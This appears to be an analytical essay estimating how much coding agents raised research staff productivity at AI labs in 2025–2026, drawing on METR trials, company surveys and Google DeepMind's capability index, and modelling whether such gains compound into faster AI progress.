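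### METR's trials

Trials can avoid some of these problems by comparing similar tasks with and without AI. METR ran its first such trial from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

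The slowdown was never a good guide to what AI could do for everyone, and METR (2025) cited the trial as a result that readers could overgeneralise. The tools have also improved since then. The best Claude model at the time could manage tasks of about an hour and a half. A year later, METR found that Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours, close to the limit of what its tests could measure.

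The developers thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed when the true figure was about 0.84, so they overestimated by a factor of 1.4. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their 4x would really be about 2.8x. If they overestimated by the same number of percentage points (about 40), it would be about 3.6x. The staff may be better judges than the developers because they have used agents for longer, but nobody has compared their estimates with measurements.

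METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported that AI reduced task time by 18% for the ten developers who had also been in the first trial, and by 4% for the 47 new ones. These are uplifts of about 1.2x and 1.04x. The confidence intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, so both include no effect.

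METR considers these results unreliable and probably too low, because developers increasingly refused to work without AI. Some wouldn't take part at all, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

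A few such tasks can change the uplift a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take four hours each by hand, and AI saves 10% of that time. The other two take 20 hours each by hand and two hours each with AI. The whole list takes 72 hours by hand and about 33 with AI, an uplift of 2.2x. If the developer submits only the eight smaller tasks, the trial will show an uplift of 1.1x.

Some developers also failed to finish tasks that they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent ran. If an agent works for an hour and the developer supervises it for ten minutes, the developer could report that the task took either ten minutes or an hour.

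*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) examines whether some tasks or developers had larger speedups than the average. The overall speedup was 6%, and estimates for particular tasks and developers ranged from about 5% to 25%. With assumptions chosen to favour a high figure, the average rose to 20%. So there was no fourfold gain among the tasks in the trial, but no reanalysis can measure the effect on tasks and people that the trial didn't include.

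METR also used transcripts of seven of its technical staff working with Claude Code in January 2026 to estimate how long the same tasks would have taken by hand. It estimated time savings of between 1.5x and 13x, with some sign that people who ran several agents at once saved more (METR, 2026). But the estimates cover only tasks people had chosen to give to an agent. METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the productivity gain and thinks the real gain was substantially lower.

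### Companies and open-source projects

Studies of ordinary work avoid the problem of developers refusing to take part, but they usually count changes to code. In their JetBrains study, Agarwal and colleagues cite two that followed engineers over time. At one company, a mandate to double merged pull requests raised them 2.09-fold, while spending on AI rose at least twentyfold. In the other study, engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks they used GitHub Copilot most than in weeks they didn't use it.

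Both figures probably overstate the gain. Engineers can meet a pull request target by splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. They also tend to use an assistant most in weeks when they have the most code to write.

*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects that adopted coding agents with similar projects that hadn't. In the 401 projects where an agent was the first visible AI tool, commits rose by 36% and lines added by 77%. In another 117 projects, where developers had already used AI-assisted editors, agents made almost no difference to either measure. The code became more complex in both groups, by 35% and 43%, which could slow down later work.

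Most of these projects adopted agents in the spring or summer of 2025, and volunteers may have had little time to review the extra changes. The results are therefore a poor guide to what happened at Anthropic, where code per person rose eightfold even though people had also used AI before agents. But the results do show that lines of code can rise about twice as much as commits, which is another reason to be cautious about the eightfold figure.

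### Work that wasn't worth doing before

Much of the disagreement would remain even if everyone measured time perfectly. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes three kinds of uplift: on the tasks people did before AI, on the tasks they do now, and in the value of what they produce.

METR gives the example of an engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes. The engineer still spends half the day on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

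The old day's work would now take six hours, an uplift of 1.33x. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5x. The gain in value is between these two figures if the engineer divides the day sensibly. It is 1.41x if the value of the work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, which is higher when the two are balanced.

The three figures get further apart as AI speeds up some tasks more than others. If a pull request used to take five hours and now takes one, the uplift is 1.67x on the old tasks, 2.24x in value and 3x on the new tasks. All three are correct, so two careful engineers with the same job could give very different answers to a vague question about uplift.

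Anthropic's poll was about projects that people would have worked on regardless. Taken literally, this is close to uplift on old tasks, which should be lower than the gain in value, so the 4x figure would underestimate that gain. But METR suspects that people answering Anthropic's surveys think of the tasks they do now, which would make 4x an overestimate.

One small task can make an answer of this kind very large. METR gives the example of someone who spends four hours of a 40-hour week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI doesn't help with anything else, the whole week's work would have taken 3.9 times as long without it (0.9 + 0.1 × 30). Anthropic's staff reported almost exactly this figure, but the website in the example might be worth very little.

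METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for a job that someone does only because AI has made it easy. Such tasks also distort any count of finished work. Suppose an engineer used to finish ten tasks a week, each worth one unit, and now finishes 40. Half of the 30 added tasks are as valuable as the old ones. The engineer used to skip the other 15 because each is worth only a tenth of a normal task. The number of finished tasks has quadrupled, but their total value has risen only from 10 units to 26.5.

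The week's work is now worth 10 + 15 + 1.5 = 26.5 units. The number of tasks has risen fourfold, but the value has risen only 2.65-fold. Counting tasks puts the added value at 30 units when it is really 16.5, an overstatement of more than 80%. The result is very sensitive to the share of minor tasks:

| Share of the 30 added tasks worth a tenth of a normal one | Rise in number of tasks | Rise in value |
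|---|---|---|
| None | 4x | 4x |
| Half | 4x | 2.65x |
| 90% | 4x | 1.57x |
| All | 4x | 1.3x |

The minor tasks aren't necessarily a waste of time. A task that would take five hours by hand but takes 12 minutes with an agent is worth doing if it is more valuable than 12 minutes of ordinary work. Kwa uses this reasoning to set a minimum value for such tasks. If engineers choose their work sensibly, a task that AI makes 25 times faster should be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as other work that would take as long by hand. This minimum may not hold for an engineer who builds dashboards for fun.

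### The most likely range

The evidence best fits an uplift of 1.5x to 3x in the value of the work Anthropic's research staff did in the spring and summer of 2026, and the true figure was probably nearer 2x than 3x. Technical workers in METR's survey reported 1.4x to 2x. Those answers are probably somewhat inflated, but Anthropic's staff had more practice and better tools, including unreleased models that most respondents didn't have. Kwa's formula gives about 2x after a large allowance for longer code. The uplift would reach 3x only if most of the extra code were as useful as the old code, or if AI also helped a good deal with work other than coding.

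The range is an average for people who spent about half their time on code. An engineer who used to program most of the day could plausibly have gained 3x or more, while a manager or senior scientist who rarely programmed might have gained 1.5x or less. Tenfold gains are believable on a single well-specified task with good tests, but they don't apply to a whole job, because the person still has to decide what to build and persuade colleagues to use it.

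There is much less evidence about the other labs. Meta reported a 30% rise in output per engineer, but that figure covers a broad mix of engineers in 2025, before the latest models. METR's trial supports a gain of between zero and about 25% for experienced open-source developers using the tools of late 2025. The gain was probably larger for developers who refused to work without AI.

The figures for lab staff have probably risen since the summer, because the models have improved. However, Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5 model still rates it well below the company's human engineers at automated AI research and development.

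### What a lab could measure

A lab could narrow the range considerably with records it already has. It could check how many hours researchers spend on code now and compare that with an estimate based on calendars and repository activity from before 2025. Engineers could also redo a sample of old tasks with agents to see how much longer the new code is. Kwa thinks better data of this kind would settle several of the main doubts about the eightfold figure.

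Surveys would be more useful if they asked about value instead of speed. METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, who may judge workers' output more soberly than the workers themselves do. It also wants to survey the same respondents again to see whether their predicted gains match the gains they later report.

The best evidence would come from an experiment on ordinary work. METR suggests short, intensive trials with higher pay, and possibly trials in which each person uses AI either for everything or for nothing. The second design would stop developers from withholding particular tasks, though some would still refuse to join. A lab could recruit participants more easily than METR, because it can make the experiment part of its employees' normal jobs.

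For example, a lab could choose 130 researchers and have a random half of them work without AI for a month. Managers from other teams would then rate the value of everyone's results without knowing who had used AI. Suppose the standard deviation of the value of people's work equals its average, and the true uplift is 2x. The experiment would typically give a 95% interval of about 1.4x to 2.8x, which would rule out both no gain and the 4x from the poll. Comparing each person's results with their own earlier work would make the estimate more precise.

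If AI doubles output, 65 people working without it for a month would produce about 32 person-months less, which is only 0.6% of a month's work at a company with 5,300 employees. Withholding only the newest model when it first becomes available would lose less output. This version would measure the gain from one model to the next, and far fewer people would refuse to take part.

The lab should ideally assign whole teams instead of individuals, although that would take more people. If one researcher's agents produce twice as many changes and a colleague spends the afternoon reviewing them, comparing individuals could count the researcher's gain and make the colleague look less productive. Comparing teams would include both the extra changes and the time spent reviewing them.

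## Does higher output per person speed up AI progress?

Agents can raise a lab's output per person a good deal without making its models improve much faster. Besides code, better models require computing power, experiments that run for days or weeks, and decisions about what to try. How much progress speeds up depends on how much of the work was coding and how much the other parts slow progress.

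### How far faster coding extends a fixed staff

Amdahl's law gives the speedup of a whole computer program when one part of it gets faster. The same arithmetic works for a group of people. If coding took a share p of working time before agents, and agents make it s times faster, then the same work now takes p/s of the old total time for coding and 1 − p for everything else. If every project needs the same mix of tasks, total output rises by a factor of 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

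Suppose a project used to take 40 hours, 20 for coding and 20 for everything else, such as planning, reading results and talking to colleagues. (The numbers in these examples are illustrative.) Agents make coding eight times faster, so it now takes 2.5 hours and the whole project takes 22.5. Output per person rises to 40/22.5, or 1.78 times, its old level, so 100 people can do what once took 178. Coding falls from half of their hours to 11%.

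Agents' code also needs extra review. If that adds four hours per project, a tenth of the old total, the project takes 26.5 hours and the gain falls to 1.51x. Even if coding were instant and needed no extra review, the project would take 20 hours, so the gain could not exceed 2x.

| Share of time spent coding before agents | Coding 8x faster | Coding 8x faster, with extra review | Instant coding, no extra review |
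|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.21x | 1.08x | 1.25x |
| 50% | 1.78x | 1.51x | 2x |
| 70% | 2.58x | 2.05x | 3.33x |

The share of their time that staff spent coding before they had agents affects the results more than anything else in the table, and no lab has published a measurement of it. In this table, a senior scientist who spent one day a week on code gains almost nothing, while someone who programmed most of the time can double their output.

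Once coding is eight times faster, speeding it up further achieves little. In the 26.5-hour project, doubling that speed would raise the overall gain from 1.51x to only 1.58x. Halving the extra review instead would raise it to 1.63x, and cutting a quarter of the time spent on everything else would raise it to 1.86x. On these numbers, the Claude Code team had good reason to spend more than six months automating its reviews.

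In this example, coding speed rises eightfold, which is different from the eightfold rise in merged code per person at Anthropic. If every project needed the same mix of tasks, code per person would rise only 1.78x, the same as all other output. For it to rise eightfold, agents must be writing more code for the same task, or people must have changed what they work on.

### When people choose different projects

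People have reason to change what they work on, because agents speed up some projects much more than others. Suppose researchers can also choose projects that need 36 hours of coding and four hours of other work. Before agents, one of these took as long as a balanced project but was worth half as much, so nobody did it. With coding eight times faster, it takes 8.5 hours.

A researcher who switches entirely to these projects finishes 4.7 of them in a 40-hour week. Together they are worth 2.35 times as much as the old week's work, compared with 1.78 times for someone who sticks to balanced projects. The gain can exceed the 2x limit because that limit applies only if every project needs as much thinking as before.

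Meanwhile, the amount of code rises about 8.5-fold, close to the figure for Anthropic. The numbers in this example are invented, but they illustrate how code can grow several times faster than the value of the work even when people make sensible choices.

At a workshop that Toner and colleagues held in July 2025, an employee of a frontier AI company described using internal tools to generate around a thousand reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks for models. That was far more than the employee could have made alone, and the environments would go directly into training future models.

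Switching to projects of this kind helps only while good ones remain. If the next batch were worth a third as much as a balanced project, the researcher's week would be worth 1.57 times the old one, and the researcher would do better to go back to balanced projects. A lab could probably use many more training environments than people had time to write by hand, but the thousandth would probably be less useful than the first.

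### Experiments also need chips

Lab employees interviewed by Forethought said that computing power and run time already limited large experiments in 2024. If agents help researchers prepare twice as many large experiments but the lab has the same number of chips, most of the extra experiments wait in a queue.

Chips are scarce even at Google, which designs its own. Koray Kavukcuoglu became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, and part of his job is settling disputes over chips, according to *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (Morris, 2026), an Arabic version of a Financial Times interview. Kavukcuoglu said that teams would inevitably compete for computing power and budgets.

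A simple way to include computing power is to assume that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of the product of staff output and computing power. If computing power stays the same, a 1.78x rise in output speeds up progress by 1.33x. With the extra review, output rises 1.51x and progress speeds up by 1.23x. The most plausible range of output gains for Anthropic's research staff in 2026, 1.5x to 3x, would speed up progress by roughly 1.2x to 1.7x.

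By the same formula, four times as much computing power would double the pace even if nobody worked any faster. Anthropic's spending on computing has been growing about fourfold each year. Much of that spending goes to answering customers' requests, but the comparison suggests that new chips could easily speed up a lab's progress more than coding agents do.

The square root is a convenient assumption, and researchers disagree about how well their labour can replace computing power. People with more time can save computing power by designing experiments that need fewer chips, stopping failing runs sooner, and making the code more efficient. If an experiment's code runs twice as fast, the same chips can run twice as many experiments. Claude has become very good at making small training programs run faster.

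Some ideas work on a small model and fail on a large one, and only a large run can show which. For example, the method that Claude's agents found for supervising a stronger model didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. A long pretraining run also takes about as long with 200 people monitoring it as with 20.

The square-root formula has an elasticity of substitution of 1. The table compares it with elasticities of 0.5, where labour is a poor substitute for computing power, and 2, where it is a good one. All three cases assume that labour and computing power start out equally important and that computing power stays fixed.

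| Rise in staff output | Labour replaces chips poorly | Square-root formula | Labour replaces chips well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.78x | 1.28x | 1.33x | 1.36x |
| 10x | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.3x |
| 100x | 2.0x | 10x | 30x |

The choice of assumption hardly matters when output per person is 1.78x, but at 100x it determines whether progress becomes twice as fast or thirty times as fast.

That helps to explain a finding from the workshop. Toner and colleagues report that participants with strong views tended to fall into two groups. One expected rapid progress towards highly automated research and very advanced AI, and the other expected slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data on automation will settle the disagreement, because the groups made different assumptions about how AI research works. The top row of the table supports this doubt, since nobody can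 measure a lab's progress precisely enough to tell 1.28x from 1.36x.

### What Google DeepMind's index can detect

Google DeepMind has tried to measure its progress, and Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon found no significant acceleration from AI. According to Decrypt, part of the evidence was an internal measure, the General Capability Index, which had been rising at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment.

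A capability index combines many tests into one score. Individual benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, so a lab can't follow several years of progress with a single benchmark. Epoch AI's public index estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability by choosing the values that best fit all the known results. This puts models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

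If Google's index works in a similar way, its trend is a reasonable measure of how fast the models are improving, but not of the effort required. A lab might need far more work for its latest ten points than for the previous ten, in which case even a steady rise would be an achievement.

Whether a modest gain is detectable in an index depends on how much individual models' scores vary and how long the gain has lasted. Suppose an index rises by 12 points a year, the lab releases one model each quarter, and a typical model scores about two points above or below the trend. If agents then speed up progress by 1.33x, the index rises by one extra point per quarter.

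After six months, the newest model would be about two points above the old trend, which is within the usual variation. After a year, the gap would be four points, and the lab would probably notice because several models in a row would tend to be above the trend. A 10% speed-up would add only 1.2 points in a year and could go unnoticed for much longer. If the pace of progress had doubled, the newest model would be six points above the trend after six months, which would be easy to notice.

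At Google, the biggest change in coding was also very recent. Code changes with about 75% AI involvement (presumably 75% or more) rose from nearly 44% of all changes in April to 91% in September, according to safety report figures cited in The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Argon reached its first users on September 30, so staff had done much of the work on it before agents were writing most of the code in almost every change. The steady index is therefore good evidence that AI hadn't doubled Google's pace by the autumn, but weak evidence against a gain of a fifth or a third.

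A model above the trend could also be the start of an acceleration. Google's explanation for Argon is plausible, but the index can't confirm it, because more chips, more staff and better agents would all raise the same score. To separate their effects, Google would need to know what the same people and chips would have produced without AI.

Outside tests fit Google's explanation fairly well. *Gemini 4 Argon: Google is back as one of the top three labs* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis's own index, 12 points more than Gemini 3.8 Flash. But Flash models are Google's smaller and cheaper ones, and Google hadn't released a larger proprietary model for more than seven months. Argon matched the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but it produced an average of 62,000 tokens per task, compared with Astra's 27,000. Some of Argon's performance therefore seems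 to come from using a lot of computing power.

Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and slightly behind the two leading models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as the closest Gemini had come to the frontier since February. Google was catching up, which a large company can do by spending more, particularly when its rivals have already shown what is possible.

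### Kavukcuoglu's explanation for the faster releases

Less than two months after the safety report, Kavukcuoglu appeared to contradict it. The News International reported that, in the interview published on November 29, he described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases. The term here means that AI helps scientists design, train, debug and improve its successors. "Major factor" is the reporter's paraphrase, and the published accounts of the interview give no figure for the effect.

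Kavukcuoglu had sounded more cautious in a company podcast a few days earlier. Schock (2026), in *Deepmind*, reports that agents now control some of the lab's computing power and plan and evaluate experiments for the next Gemini model, but Kavukcuoglu said the lab was still some way from recursive self-improvement. Most likely, he used the term in two senses, one for AI that helps people build the next model and one for AI that builds it without them. Google's safety report fits the first, weaker sense, because it also found that some parts of the research were becoming automated.

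The statements also cover different periods. Google assessed Argon, the first of four Gemini 4 models, while Kavukcuoglu looked back on all four after the last came out in mid-November. Agents may have contributed more to the later models, but two months is a short time to go from no significant acceleration to a major one. Some of the apparent speed also comes from counting releases. According to Morris, the four models are tuned differently for speed or for deep research, so they aren't four generations of technology. Agents could help a lab tune, test and release more versions without making the underlying research much faster.

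AI could be a major factor in progress even if progress doesn't speed up. Suppose improvements became harder to find this year, so that without AI the same staff and chips would have made only 75% as much progress as last year. If AI raised that pace by a third, progress would stay on trend (0.75 × 4/3 = 1). AI would account for a quarter of the year's improvement, but the index would show no acceleration.

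So both statements can be true. Google's safety report is still the better evidence on whether progress has sped up, because it compares the lab's models with a trend. In the interview, Kavukcuoglu gave another reason for the recovery. He said that nothing had made the lab good overnight, and that investments and bets from six or seven months earlier had gradually produced results. Google explained Argon's score in a similar way.

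He also had reason to present those results confidently. The month before, Alphabet, Google's parent company, had lost half a trillion dollars of market value in a day after investors reacted coolly to its plan to spend $205 billion on AI in 2026.

By the autumn, AI had most likely sped up Google's progress modestly, though probably less than the company's extra chips had. A speedup of that size would be hard to see in the index, and someone who watched agents run experiments every day could sincerely consider it major.

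### Do the gains compound?

Anthropic expects agents to keep accelerating AI progress even if people always have to set the direction, because big ideas are rare and most progress is incremental. If setting the direction is a single-digit percentage of the work and Claude does the rest, each researcher can steer far more projects. The company calls this the conservative reading of its evidence and thinks it still implies "compounding acceleration".

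Anthropic's examples of big ideas are the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. Noam Shazeer helped invent both, and Morris lists him among several veteran researchers who left Google after its reorganisation in the summer of 2026. Google's models still regained ground that autumn. This is what we would expect if Anthropic's argument is right, but it is weak evidence, because the researchers had left only months before and the new models were partly built on earlier work. If ideas of that importance come years apart, the effect of losing the people who have them should also take years to appear.

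If agents double the pace of research once, progress is twice as fast from then on but doesn't keep accelerating. Gains compound only if each model speeds up work on the next one by more than the previous model did.

Suppose a lab takes 12 months to develop a model, and each new model doubles the speed of the work agents do. People's share of the work never gets faster. The table shows the months needed for five successive models. The columns for fixed chips use the square-root formula.

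| Model | People do 5%, ample chips | People do 5%, fixed chips | People do 50%, ample chips | People do 50%, fixed chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 9.0 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 4.9 | 6.8 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 6.4 | 8.7 |

Development gets faster in every column, so Anthropic is right that gains can build on each other even if the models' research taste doesn't improve. But the fifth model takes less than six weeks under the most favourable assumptions and almost nine months under the least favourable. The argument depends on how much of the work people have to do and whether there are enough chips.

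So far, people still seem to do much more than a single-digit percentage of the work. If their share were 5% and agents did the rest instantly, each researcher would produce 20 times as much as before. A researcher whose output has doubled still spends half as long on each unit of work as before agents, whether setting directions, checking results or repairing mistakes. Even with the fourfold gain that Anthropic's research staff reported, each unit would still take a quarter of the original time.

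Anthropic could fairly reply that this remainder is shrinking. Its engineers have already stopped reviewing some changes, and the success rate on open-ended coding tasks has risen quickly. But Anthropic also expects new bottlenecks to appear elsewhere, and thinks the ability to spot and fix them may become an organisation's most important skill.

Another objection draws on Anthropic's own argument that much of research can be automated. The company describes large-scale progress as "mostly a function of tools and resources", which determine how many experiments a lab can run and how quickly. This makes individual insight less important and chips more important, but agents can't produce more chips by writing code. The fixed-chip columns would then be the relevant ones, unless agents also find ways to get more out of each chip. Anthropic accepts something similar about the distant future, when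 it expects that computing power and discoveries about efficiency would determine the speed of progress if AI did all the research.

The table also assumes that every model takes the same amount of work. If each one took twice as much as the last, the most favourable column would go from 12 months for the first model to 21 for the fifth, so the lab would be slowing down despite having much better agents. Anthropic considers whether its upward curves might flatten, either because more data and computing can improve a model only so far or because chips and energy run short. It thinks this is unlikely, since progress has not yet slowed on any capability it measures.

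Anthropic offers some evidence that progress has already accelerated. The length of software tasks that models can complete reliably used to double about every seven months, and more recently has doubled about every four. At the new rate, task length would grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old rate.

Yet Anthropic's examples from its own models don't show an acceleration after coding agents arrived. The tasks its best model could complete became about 22 times longer between March 2024 and March 2025, but only eight times longer over the following year. Claude Code came out near the end of the faster year, so it can't have caused most of that growth.

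Three models are too few to show that progress slowed, especially since the early estimates are rough. But the timing suggests that something else produced much of the acceleration. One candidate is reinforcement learning on programming problems, the kind of work these tasks measure.

Anthropic's argument is therefore a sound account of what could happen, but weaker evidence that it is happening. Agents could speed up the next model without good research taste, but only if they took over much more of the checking and decision-making than they had by the autumn of 2026, and if the lab had enough chips to run what they proposed.

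### No lab has kept its workforce fixed

All of these calculations hold the number of staff constant, and usually computing power too. No lab has ever kept them constant. Anthropic's headcount grew more than fivefold between November 2024 and September 2026, while its spending on computing roughly quadrupled each year. Google was also increasing its investment.

Growth on this scale makes the effect of agents hard to see. At that rate, Anthropic's spending on computing would have grown about 13-fold over those 22 months. By the square-root formula, the extra people and chips alone should have made its progress about eight times as fast, while the agents in the example would have made it 1.33 times as fast.

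There is no evidence that Anthropic's models improve eight times as fast as they did in 2024. Much of the growth went to sales staff and serving customers, and some of the new employees were probably still learning the job. Improvements have probably also become harder to find. If so, a lab that stopped hiring and buying chips would progress more slowly, and agents might make up only part of the loss.

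A lab could get closer to an answer by comparing its capability index with the staff time and computing power that went into each model, instead of tracking the index over time. If recent models scored higher than earlier ones would have with the same resources, the reason might be agents or better ideas. To tell the two apart, the lab would have to record which improvements came from work that agents had done.
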